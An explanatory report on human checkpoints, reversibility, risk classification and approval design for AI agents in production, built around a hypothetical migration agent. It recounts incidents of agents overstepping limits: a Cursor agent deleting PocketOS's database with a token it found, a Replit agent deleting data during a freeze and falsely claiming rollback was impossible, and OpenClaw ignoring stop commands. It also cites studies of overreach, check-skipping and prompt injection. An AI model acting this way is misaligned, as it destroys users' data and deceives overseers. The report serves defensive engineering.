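# Human checkpoints, timeouts, rollback and safe defaults for autonomous workflows in production

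## What autonomous workflows do in production and how they go wrong

An autonomous workflow is a multi-step process that software carries out without a person directing each step. Companies have run these workflows for decades. Examples include scheduled jobs that copy a database every night and pipelines that test new code and install it on servers. Many run in production, meaning the live systems and data that real users depend on. Engineers usually try changes first in staging, a separate system that resembles production but that customers don't use.

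Most of these workflows follow a fixed script, a list of commands written in advance. When a command fails in a way the writer did not foresee, the script either stops or continues as if the command had worked. An agent is a language model that chooses and runs actions through tools to complete a task. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. In its example, an agent is filing expense receipts when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not have the cap figure, so it offers to look up the company's expense policy. A script would have ended in an error message. People use agents for this flexibility, but it also means that an agent can respond to an obstacle with a step nobody anticipated.

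A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request such as "run this query" or "send this message to that address". The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the call and passes the result back. It also stores the state of the task, because a model does not inherently remember what happened two steps earlier, as Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* points out. Every tool call passes through the harness, so it is an obvious place to enforce limits. But if one of the tools is a general command line, the agent can reach whatever that command line can reach.

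Many calls also need a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to another system that the caller has permission. The receiving system checks the credential but not the reason for the call. If it accepts the call, the result may be a side effect, which is a change outside the workflow's own memory, such as a deleted row or a sent email. In Anthropic's example of a flight-booking agent, the agent may report that it has booked the flight, but the flight is booked only if the database holds a reservation.

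Most of what agents do is harmless. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls made by software belonging to Anthropic's customers. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and one of the riskier clusters was deploying fixes to production web applications. About 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. These figures are rough because a Claude model judged each call on its own, without seeing the customer's wider system.

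Teams have tended to let their agents take only a few steps without human intervention. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and conducted 20 interviews. According to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), it found that 68% of production agents ran at most ten steps before a person had to step in. Agents are now working for longer without interruption. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

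### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, a widely used programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gave a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab gave one from the hosting company, Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the sequence of events but disagree about some of the blame.

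The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It could have stopped and reported the problem. The first missing control was software that forced it to stop. Crane's project rules called for caution with destructive commands, but they were only text for the model to read.

The agent then searched for another credential and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The episode would have ended with that search if the harness had limited the agent to the files it needed for the task, or if the token had been stored where the agent could not read it.

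The token also gave access to far more than web domains. Crane complains that every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to a single project and environment, but concedes that the creation steps did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. On either account, a token made for one small job could delete a production database, and the missing control was a credential limited to that job.

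The agent used this token to send a single request to Railway's API, which lets programs give the service commands. The request deleted the volume, or unit of storage, that held the production data. The deletion took effect immediately, with no confirmation step. If a person had deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard, the company would have delayed the deletion for 48 hours and provided an undo button. This step therefore lacked both a person's approval before the request and a delay after it.

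The deletion took nine seconds, too fast for anyone watching a screen to step in, so any protection had to act before the call or allow the deletion to be undone. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so the 48-hour window would very probably have been enough on its own if it had covered the API. Railway has since extended it to the API.

The deletion also erased the volume's backups, because Railway kept them on the same volume. The missing control was a recent backup, stored elsewhere, that the customer could reach. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS resumed service from that copy, and Crane spent the Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

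Accounts of the aftermath disagree. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reports an outage of more than 30 hours. In Crane's own post, 30 hours is the time since the deletion, during which Railway could not say whether recovery was possible; by then PocketOS was already running on the old backup. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, treats the missing months as permanently lost. That was a fair reading of Crane's first post, but Railway also kept off-site disaster backups, and it later restored the data from backups that Crane could not see or reach. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive as saying that this took 30 minutes once the two men were in touch. Leib puts the recovery on Sunday, while Tom's Hardware's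 *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement with Monday's date, a difference that time zones could explain. The accounts also disagree on the day of the deletion. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* gives 24 April, which fits Crane's "Friday afternoon"; Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but that date was a Saturday. The recovery itself is reasonably certain, because customer and supplier both confirm it despite having every reason to quarrel.

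Much of the coverage focused on the agent's "confession", in which it wrote that it had guessed the volume belonged to staging only and had broken its own rules. The confession deserves less weight than it got, because a model asked to explain itself writes a plausible explanation, not a log of what caused the action. Also, the rule it quoted forbids destructive git commands (git is a tool for tracking versions of code), and deleting a storage volume is not a git command.

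### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, based partly on the company's internal incident log.

The first cause is overeager initiative, where the agent understands the goal and tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. In one logged case, a deploy command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check. The second is an honest mistake about the blast radius, which is how many systems, records or people an action can harm if it is wrong. For instance, an agent may mistake a shared resource for a test copy. The third is prompt injection, where an attacker hides commands in a file or web page and the agent obeys them as though they came from the user. The last is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic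 wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time, though it tests each model for it.

The PocketOS incident seems to combine the first two. Anthropic gives an agent's use of a credential it found as an example of overeagerness, and the guess about staging was an honest mistake, if the agent's account is right. The difference matters a lot to someone training models but less to someone running a production system, because Anthropic proposes blocking the action in all four cases. A control has to catch any action beyond what the user authorised, whatever the agent's reason for it, and "overreach" is a convenient word for such actions.

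### How often agents overreach

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), mainly at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities, made the most careful measurement of overreach in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 documented cases and built 286 test tasks from them. Each task specifies the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list of actions the instruction does not authorise. A run counts as overreach if the agent takes any action on the list, even if no harm follows. They tested four models in a simulated environment, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. Each combination attempted every task once, for a total of 6,864 runs.

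Agents overreached in 1,315 runs, or 19.2%. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, reasoning effort and harness to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made no overall difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high), and combinations that completed more tasks did not overreach less. The harness had some influence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overreached in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

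In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). The ordinary pressures included outdated documentation and permitted routes that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut. The credential mismatch at PocketOS was a pressure of this kind.

The one-in-five figure is best read as the rate at which current agents exceed their authority when a situation tempts them and no outside control stops them. It does not apply to ordinary work, because every task is based on a known failure and contains some temptation, and the researchers deliberately left the forbidden action technically possible. Only 32 of the 286 tasks concern software development. Other features lower the figure, since runs lasted about five minutes at most and unlisted kinds of overreach were not counted.

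A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that overreach depends more on the temptation a task presents than on chance. The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and harness. If overreach happened at random in about a fifth of runs, nearly half of these sets of three runs would have contained at least one case, but only 24.3% did. The same agent tends to overreach on the same task, which may help people work out in advance where controls belong.

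Runs in which the agent consulted the user before finishing had a lower overreach rate than runs in which it did not (14.0% against 21.6%), but Zhang and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect. The simulated user always answered and always refused anything out of bounds. In 214 of the 313 runs in which the agent both asked a question and overreached, it asked nothing until after its first unauthorised action.

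Writing the limits into the instruction looks more promising. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave Claude Code two versions of harmless requests. It never overreached when the request stated the authorised scope, but did so in 17.1% of cases when that statement was removed. Qu and colleagues are wary of the zero rate because they think an agent given an explicit list of permissions follows the text and stops inferring boundaries for itself. PocketOS also had written rules. A clear instruction is easy to write and worth giving, but it covers only the dangers its author thought of.

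*SNARE* (2026) reports that 19.51% of its harmless coding tasks led to unauthorised actions. This is close to 19.2%, but probably by coincidence, since *SNARE* designs its scenarios to elicit this behaviour. In one example, all four of the agents shown exposed production credentials when asked only to migrate an old database to a new structure.

### Four controls and a migration agent

Four kinds of control can keep such mistakes small. A human checkpoint holds an action until a person approves or refuses it. Timeouts and deadlines limit how long a step may wait, or a workflow may run, before the harness treats it as failed. Rollback returns a system to an earlier state after a change. If the effect cannot be undone, compensation offsets it with a new action, such as a refund. Safe defaults specify in advance what happens when something fails, including one of these controls, so that a stopped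 workflow does not keep doing harm.

An invented workflow, the migration agent, gives these controls something to work on. A migration changes the structure of a database, and engineers usually write it as a file of commands that runs in order. Prisma, a maker of database tools, admits that such tools have historically done almost nothing to protect people from their own mistakes at this point. The agent has four things to do:

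1. Add a new column to a company's live orders table.
2. Fill that column for 40 million existing rows, in 400 batches of 100,000. Each batch takes 90 seconds, so the whole step takes ten hours.
3. Drop the old column, which the new one replaces.
4. Email 12,000 customers about the change.

The work needs a credential that can alter the production database and another for the mail service. A person approving every batch would have to answer 400 requests over ten hours. The agent can recompute a badly filled row from the old column until the third step, after which the live table no longer holds the original values. The emails are harder to undo because, as Vanlightly observes in *Remediation*, nobody can unread a message.

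Suppose batch 250 fails a little over six hours in because the database has stopped accepting the agent's credential. A configuration file in the same folder contains an administrator's password. Nobody is monitoring the workflow, the new column is about five-eighths full, and customers are still placing orders.

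## Which actions are high-risk

Before the migration agent runs a command, its harness decides whether to allow it, require a person's approval or refuse it. The decision depends mostly on whether the action can be undone, how large its blast radius is, and whether the user authorised it. An action can be low-risk by one of these measures and high-risk by another. For example, reading someone's private messages changes nothing that would need to be undone, but the user may not have authorised it.

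### What "reversible" means

Automated planning, the branch of computer science that searches for sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal, has a precise definition of reversibility. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) defines an action as reversible if other actions can restore the state that existed before it ran. If a(s) is the state that results from running action a in state s, then a is uniformly reversible over a set of states S when one fixed sequence of actions, π, gives π(a(s)) = s for every s in S where a can run.

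This condition explains why overwriting data is worse than adding it. Suppose an agent sets an order's status to "shipped". The earlier status may have been "packed" or "cancelled", but the later state is the same either way, so no single sequence of actions can restore the earlier status in both cases. If the agent first copies the old status into a log, the later states differ, and an undo step can read the log to restore the old status.

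Deciding whether an undo sequence exists is NP-complete even when the sequence is limited to a modest length, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, people write the undo steps for each tool by hand.

The planning definition of reversibility doesn't specify a cost, time limit or actor, and production work needs all three. The PocketOS deletion was reversible by that definition because the data was recovered. But only Railway could restore it, and Crane spent a Saturday rebuilding bookings before it did. The undo button on Railway's dashboard also expires after 48 hours.

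Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, build these conditions into their definition. Exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, an agent that can already write that state back without anyone's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. They sort actions into five classes:

| Class | When it applies | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside | Viewing pending changes in git | Act |
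| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Saving a new version in git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or act within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the list of changes git will save next | Ask every time |
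| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Running any query that may write to a database | Never act without explicit authorisation |

The PocketOS deletion belongs in R3, because recovery needed another company's staff.

An undo can also stop being safe once someone has built on the change. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table, and someone else then added a row. Dropping the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but erased the other person's row.

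*Revisable by Design* (2026) uses a similar classification and adds that making an agent's completed actions easier to undo requires changing the tools or the workflow, for example by adding undo commands or moving irreversible steps to the end. A better model or prompt does not help with this. The migration agent already runs its irreversible steps last, dropping the old column and sending the emails.

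### Blast radius and authorisation

Reversibility alone is a poor basis for deciding which actions to block. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) scored tools in three simulated customer-service domains from 0 to 1 for how well a later action could undo them. They gave each sequence of actions the score of its least reversible step and blocked any sequence below 0.80. Average task reward rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain, and in retail it fell for five of the six models. The experiment does not establish why, but customers often request actions that cannot be fully undone, and this rule blocks those too. The experiment also does not measure how much harm the blocking prevented. Kang and colleagues say their score does not cover authorisation or overall safety.

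An action's blast radius depends on the credential as well as the command, as it did at PocketOS. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, warn that individually safe actions can be dangerous in combination. They recommend nested limits, starting with an isolated environment for the process and adding restrictions on files, network access, request rates and spending.

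Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a severity scale that combines blast radius with reversibility. A score of 0 means a fully reversible change on the user's own machine, such as overwriting a scratch file. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scores 10. A separate scale records how explicitly the user asked for the action. Keeping the scales separate makes sense because a user's request makes a deletion less likely to be a mistake but doesn't reduce the damage if it is one.

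Users may also want to be consulted about actions they have authorised. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gives the example of an assistant booking an airport ride at the user's request. The task requires payment, but the user may still want the assistant to ask before paying.

### Four hard cases

Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery to an outsider as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the message, because the recipient may already have read it. Software that tracks only the sender's mailbox can misclassify a sent email as reversible, since deleting the sent copy restores the mailbox. Incidental notifications are harder to classify. If an agent changes a calendar entry and the calendar program alerts a client, the class under their rules depends only on whether the agent can restore the entry. They acknowledge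 that a reviewer who counts the alert may choose a higher class.

A force-push is a git command that replaces the history on a shared server with the copy on one person's machine, so any versions that exist only on the server drop out of the shared history. This is routine on a branch that one person uses, but on a team's branch it can remove colleagues' work. The team can usually restore that work if a colleague still has a copy and notices in time. If the push puts a password on a public server, nobody can undo the disclosure. Ordinary pushes can also disclose secrets, so Anthropic's automated reviewer now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. The reviewer also receives the current state of the project before a git command that could discard unsaved work.

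The third case is a script with a harmless name. In JavaScript projects, the command `npm run analyze` runs whatever the project's settings file lists under "analyze", which may be a report on file sizes or malicious code from an earlier edit. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands under time pressure. Players approved this command 64.7% of the time, more often than any other threat, although the log above the prompt showed the script sending data to an outside server. They also refused `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although it only deletes files that the next build recreates. About a third of the commands in the game were threats, so these rates don't carry over to real work. Still, a command's name can mislead in either direction, so a harness has to inspect the version of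 the script that is about to run to classify it properly.

Terraform reads a written description of servers and databases and changes the real systems to match. Each item in the description has an address that includes its name. According to HashiCorp's *Refactor modules*, Terraform by default treats a changed address as an instruction to destroy the existing item and create a new one. An agent that renames a database to tidy up the description may therefore cause Terraform to delete the database and create an empty one. Changing the name back would not restore the data, because Terraform would create another empty database.

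When someone renames an item in a Terraform configuration, a "moved" block links the old name to the new one so that Terraform doesn't delete the item. If someone later removes the block as clutter, Terraform will delete the item in any system that still uses the old address. The edit to the configuration is small and reversible, so a harness that classifies only the edit will miss the danger. It needs to examine Terraform's plan, which lists the changes before Terraform makes them.

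### Sorting actions before they run

The simplest way to sort actions is by fixed rules. Huang and Zhou describe a harness that first checks the deny rules, which always take precedence. It then checks the allow rules, which let low-risk actions through, and sends everything else to a person. Fixed rules are fast and give the same answer every time, but their reliability depends on how well their patterns are written. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT, the keyword for reading data, can still call a function that changes data, so Waghmare and Sufi do not accept the keyword as proof that a command only reads. They recommend allowing only narrow forms known to be harmless, and they treat every unrecognised call as irreversible.

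Many people write much broader rules. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. It also found that 5% allowed any command outright and another 43% let a program such as Python run any code, which is nearly the same permission.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that lets tool makers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their five classes for 481 tools, and 118 differed from the labels they had assigned. Ten tools they had labelled irreversible carried a read-only hint. But their labels are only drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched.

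Yan proposes rules about consequences instead of commands. The user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. If several rules apply, the strictest takes precedence. A single "never delete" rule can cover a file manager, a mailbox, a database and any tools the user adds later. But the categories are coarse. That rule would stop the PocketOS deletion, but it would also stop the migration agent from dropping the old column as instructed. People in Yan's user study mostly chose "ask", which left the decision for later.

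Yan used a language model to assign each tool to its categories, based on the tool's name, description and list of inputs. For comparison, three people independently labelled 120 tools, a set that deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Yan used 20 of these tools to refine the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100. On those 100, its main label agreed with the human labels for 90%, and its full set of labels matched exactly for 69%. Across all 120 tools, the full set matched exactly for 72.5%, compared with 43.3% for a simple keyword search.

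Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each category. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of those that did not. Sending low-confidence cases to a person reduced the 14% to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Human review could not help much more because only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. Yan also ran the classifier ten times on each of ten difficult tools, and five of them received different action labels across runs. Ten clear tools received the same labels every time.

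The 14% is probably higher than an ordinary set of tools would give, because Yan chose hard ones. It may also be lower than an attacker could achieve, because Yan did not test deliberately misleading descriptions. A more basic limit is that the classifier labels tools rather than individual calls, so a general command-line tool gets the same labels whether the agent uses it to list a folder or delete one. Yan calls the classifier "not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own", and the results support that.

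A model that judges each call separately can take the details into account, but there may be no agreed answer for it to match. Yan's labellers agreed closely about what tools do, at 0.88 and 0.89 on measures where 1 means perfect agreement. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three language models with different assigned attitudes judge the riskiness of 125 coding-agent actions, and their agreement was only 0.52. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. Because the reviewers were simulated, the exact figure is weak evidence about people. It is still plausible that people agree less about risk than about what tools do, since how much risk to accept is partly a matter of taste. Putting numbers on the decision at least makes that judgement explicit.

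### When asking pays

Asking a person is worthwhile when it prevents more expected loss than it costs. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong and L the loss that nobody could recover afterwards. Let d be the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action, and c the cost of asking. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the reviewer still misses a share 1 − d of wrong actions, so the expected cost is p × (1 − d) × L + c. Asking is therefore cheaper when

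p × d × L > c

Blast radius and reversibility determine L. Authorisation mainly affects p, since an action the user requested is less likely to be wrong. The cost c includes the reviewer's time, the delay and the harm from wrong refusals. For example, two minutes of an engineer's time might cost $4. A 1% chance of refusing a harmless action, at a cost of $100 each time, adds $1, so c is $5.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) credits Murphy (1977) with the basic version of this rule, in which review is worthwhile if the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss. That version assumes a perfect reviewer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that its threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost, provided that the estimated chance of a fault is accurate. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* adds misses and false alarms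 for both the person and the machine. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), the reviewer takes over the task and may get it wrong. It similarly concludes that an agent should ask more readily when the reviewer is reliable, errors are serious and asking is a small burden.

Suppose one action in 500 is wrong (p = 0.002), asking a human to review an action costs $5, and the reviewer catches 13.6% of wrong actions (d = 0.136). That value of d is the share of 1,053 paid testers who refused a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. If a wrong action would lose $500,000, asking prevents 0.002 × 0.136 × $500,000 = $136 of expected loss, far more than the $5 cost. If it would lose $200, asking prevents about 5 cents. Asking breaks even when a wrong action would lose about $18,400, or $2,500 if the reviewer catches every wrong action.

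Even a weak reviewer is therefore worth asking when the possible loss is large enough. But for the $500,000 action, asking only reduces the expected loss from $1,000 to $864. Making a reliable copy first could reduce it far more, because a copy lowers L. The rule also treats a 1-in-500 chance of losing $500,000 the same as a certain loss of $1,000. A company that could not survive the larger loss should ask sooner than the rule suggests.

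The hardest number to obtain is p, and the agent's own confidence is a poor substitute. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals, and the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 comparisons. Records of how similar actions turned out are a better guide, but p can change during a run. Zhang and colleagues measured an overreach rate of 19.2% after agents met an obstacle. If p were close to that, asking would barely be worth the cost even for a $200 loss (0.192 × 0.136 × $200 = $5.22). The rate covers whole runs, so it overstates the risk of any single action. Still, a failed login or a blocked command looks like a good moment to ask.

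The formula treats each request separately, even though the same reviewer handles them all. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fifty extra requests about $200 actions would cost $250 and prevent at most $3.40 of expected loss. If the prompts caused the whole decline in refusals, those fifty requests would also reduce the expected loss prevented by a later request about a $500,000 action from $170 to $50.

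Turan simulated this effect with a reviewer who is reliable for 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the system asked about every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% at the best setting, where it asked about 64% of actions. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and no people took part.

### Classifying the migration agent's steps

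The table classifies each of the migration agent's steps by the same properties. Its last row covers the administrator's password that the agent could find after batch 250 fails.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Blast radius | Did the user authorise it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the new column | Yes, until other software stores data in it | The live orders table | Yes | Allow |
| Fill one batch | Yes, from the old column, until someone relies on the new values | 100,000 rows | Yes | Allow |
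| Drop the old column | Only from a separate copy | 40 million rows | Yes, once the new column is complete | Ask |
| Email the customers | No | 12,000 people | Yes | Ask once for the whole mailing |
| Use the administrator's password | Depends on what the agent does with it | Everything the administrator can change | No | Deny |

If a bad batch costs $200 to recompute, asking a person to approve all 400 batches would cost $2,000 and prevent about $22 of expected loss. One faulty formula could spoil every batch, but the agent can repair them all as long as the old column exists.

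Whether to ask for approval before sending the emails depends on what counts as one action. If an unwanted email costs the company $2 in support work and goodwill, asking about each one always costs more than it saves. The whole mailing puts $24,000 at risk, so a single request prevents about $6.53 of expected loss, just enough to cover its cost. A harness that classifies each email separately would send all 12,000 without asking.

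The command to drop the old column is always the same, but its risk depends on when the agent runs it. If the agent ran it just after batch 250 failed, about 15 million rows would have neither an old value nor a new one. The harness should therefore check that the new column is complete before it asks anyone to approve the drop.

The administrator's password would probably let the agent finish the job, but the user authorised the migration with a different credential, and the password gives access to far more than the orders table. A deny rule can block use of the password without any estimate of p.

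## How a human checkpoint works

When the migration agent calls a tool to drop the old column, the database doesn't change until the harness runs the call. A human checkpoint holds the call until a person approves it, whether that takes a minute or a week. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined. Agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build harnesses, now provide most of what a checkpoint needs, but it is easy to set one up badly.

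### From tool call to decision

The harness first checks the tool call against its approval rules. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a developer can mark a tool as always needing approval or write a function that decides from the arguments. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* gives the example of an email tool that waits for a person's approval only if the subject line contains "refund".

*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a work-order system that scores the risk of each tool call. The score starts at the tool's risk level, from 0 to 3. Among other adjustments, the harness adds a point if the call affects more than ten records, another if it is a batch of more than five items, and another if the action can't be undone. It subtracts a point if the call affects a single record. Calls that score 2 or more require approval. With an email tool at level 0, the mailing to 12,000 customers would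 score 3 and wait for approval, while a single email would score 0 and go out.

If a rule matches, the harness stores the call with its exact arguments. It also stores the workflow's state, because the answer may come hours later, when the program is no longer running. LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, saves the state and waits indefinitely. When the answer arrives, LangGraph restarts the current step from its beginning, so any code before the pause runs again. If that step starts by announcing the drop in the engineers' chat channel, the announcement appears twice. LangChain therefore advises developers to put side effects after the pause or make them idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a different solution for model-written code. The code runs again from the start, but the harness takes the results of completed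 calls from a log instead of repeating them.

Next, the harness notifies someone with authority over whatever is at risk, and records the decision. Cloudflare's sample code stores who decided, what they decided, when, and optionally why. But the sample accepts the approver's name from whatever program calls it. A production version has to take the name from a verified login. Otherwise, anyone who can reach the function, possibly including the agent, can approve in someone else's name.

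Reviewers often have more choices than yes and no. LangChain lets them approve a tool call, edit its arguments, reject it, or respond. Responding is meant for tools that collect an answer from the user, so the model receives the reviewer's text as a successful result. If a reviewer uses it to block a change to a column by typing "leave the column alone", the column will be safe, but the agent may treat the step as successful and go on to email the customers.

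Before it runs an approved call, the harness should check that nothing relevant has changed since the request. With one LangChain feature, the function that decides whether a call needs review runs again when the workflow resumes. If it now returns "no review needed", the tool runs regardless of the reviewer's answer. Suppose a rule requires approval only during office hours. If an agent asks to drop a database column in the afternoon and a reviewer rejects the request that evening, the harness would still drop the column.

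### Why an instruction is not a checkpoint

Many users try to get the same protection by telling the agent to wait. Two well-known incidents show how this fails.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a service for creating and hosting software. Lemkin had declared a freeze, a period in which nothing may change. According to SaaStr, he repeated this in eleven all-caps warnings. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". On the ninth day, after some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted the production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

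The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin wrote on 18 July that the rollback had worked, in a post reproduced by LatestLY. The Stack quotes Replit documentation that already described a rollback covering database changes.

None of the eleven warnings changed what the agent could do. Development and production shared one database, and SaaStr writes that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate the two databases. Fortune reports that he also promised a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze, since a user would still have to leave that mode to get any work done. Separating the databases is the stronger fix. Replit now prevents the agent from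 modifying the production database at all. When the user publishes the app, Replit applies any changes to the database's structure, but it flags those that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves.

The second incident involved Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini at her home. In February 2026 Yue asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her much larger real inbox triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary so the model can continue. Yue says the summary left out her instruction.

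Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing deletion commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she killed the running processes there. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that she lost her entire inbox, while TechBriefly (2026) puts the loss at more than 200 emails. The smaller loss is more likely, because one of the commands in the screenshot spared recent messages and those on a list to keep.

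SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the agent later told Yue it remembered her rule and had violated it. Her question had just reminded the agent of the rule, so its answer is poor evidence that the rule had survived or that her explanation is wrong.

An experiment supports Yue. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent a similar inbox and the same kind of instruction, compacted the session once it had grown long, and then sent a short message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, compared with two of the 25 in which the summary kept it. That message may explain some of the deletions, since it came only after compaction.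 But when the researchers restated the instruction in the message and kept everything else the same, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

Those 13 sessions are the better argument against relying on instructions, because the agent had just read the rule. Preserving rules more carefully would still help. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that the summarising methods they tested kept 17% of such rules on average. When they stored the rules separately and added them back after each summary, over 90% survived, and models chose the permitted option in 93% to 96% of test questions. That is a large improvement for a writing assistant, but a 4% to 7% error rate is far too high for an agent that can delete production data.

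Ordinary testing may not reveal the loss. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real coding sessions and found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Scores on standard tasks barely changed, so a team that measures only whether the agent finishes its work would not notice the problem.

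Wang, Li and Tian compare written rules of this kind to "asking the agent to promise to behave". A checkpoint in the harness would have held the first deletion for Yue's approval even if her agent had forgotten the instruction.

### What an approval covers

An approval can be too broad. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who approves one use of an email tool so that her agent can send a reply. The agent has read malicious text that makes it send out her private data first. The harness allows this because Alice approved the tool, then blocks the reply because the approval has been used up. If she had approved the exact recipient and text, the harness would have blocked the malicious call.

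This mistake occurs in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security notices from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the approval did not cover what the agent actually did. In the other five, the approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed, for example because someone had rewritten the approved script. A harness that compares only the text of the command will miss a rewritten script, so it should also store a hash of the file, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if they do.

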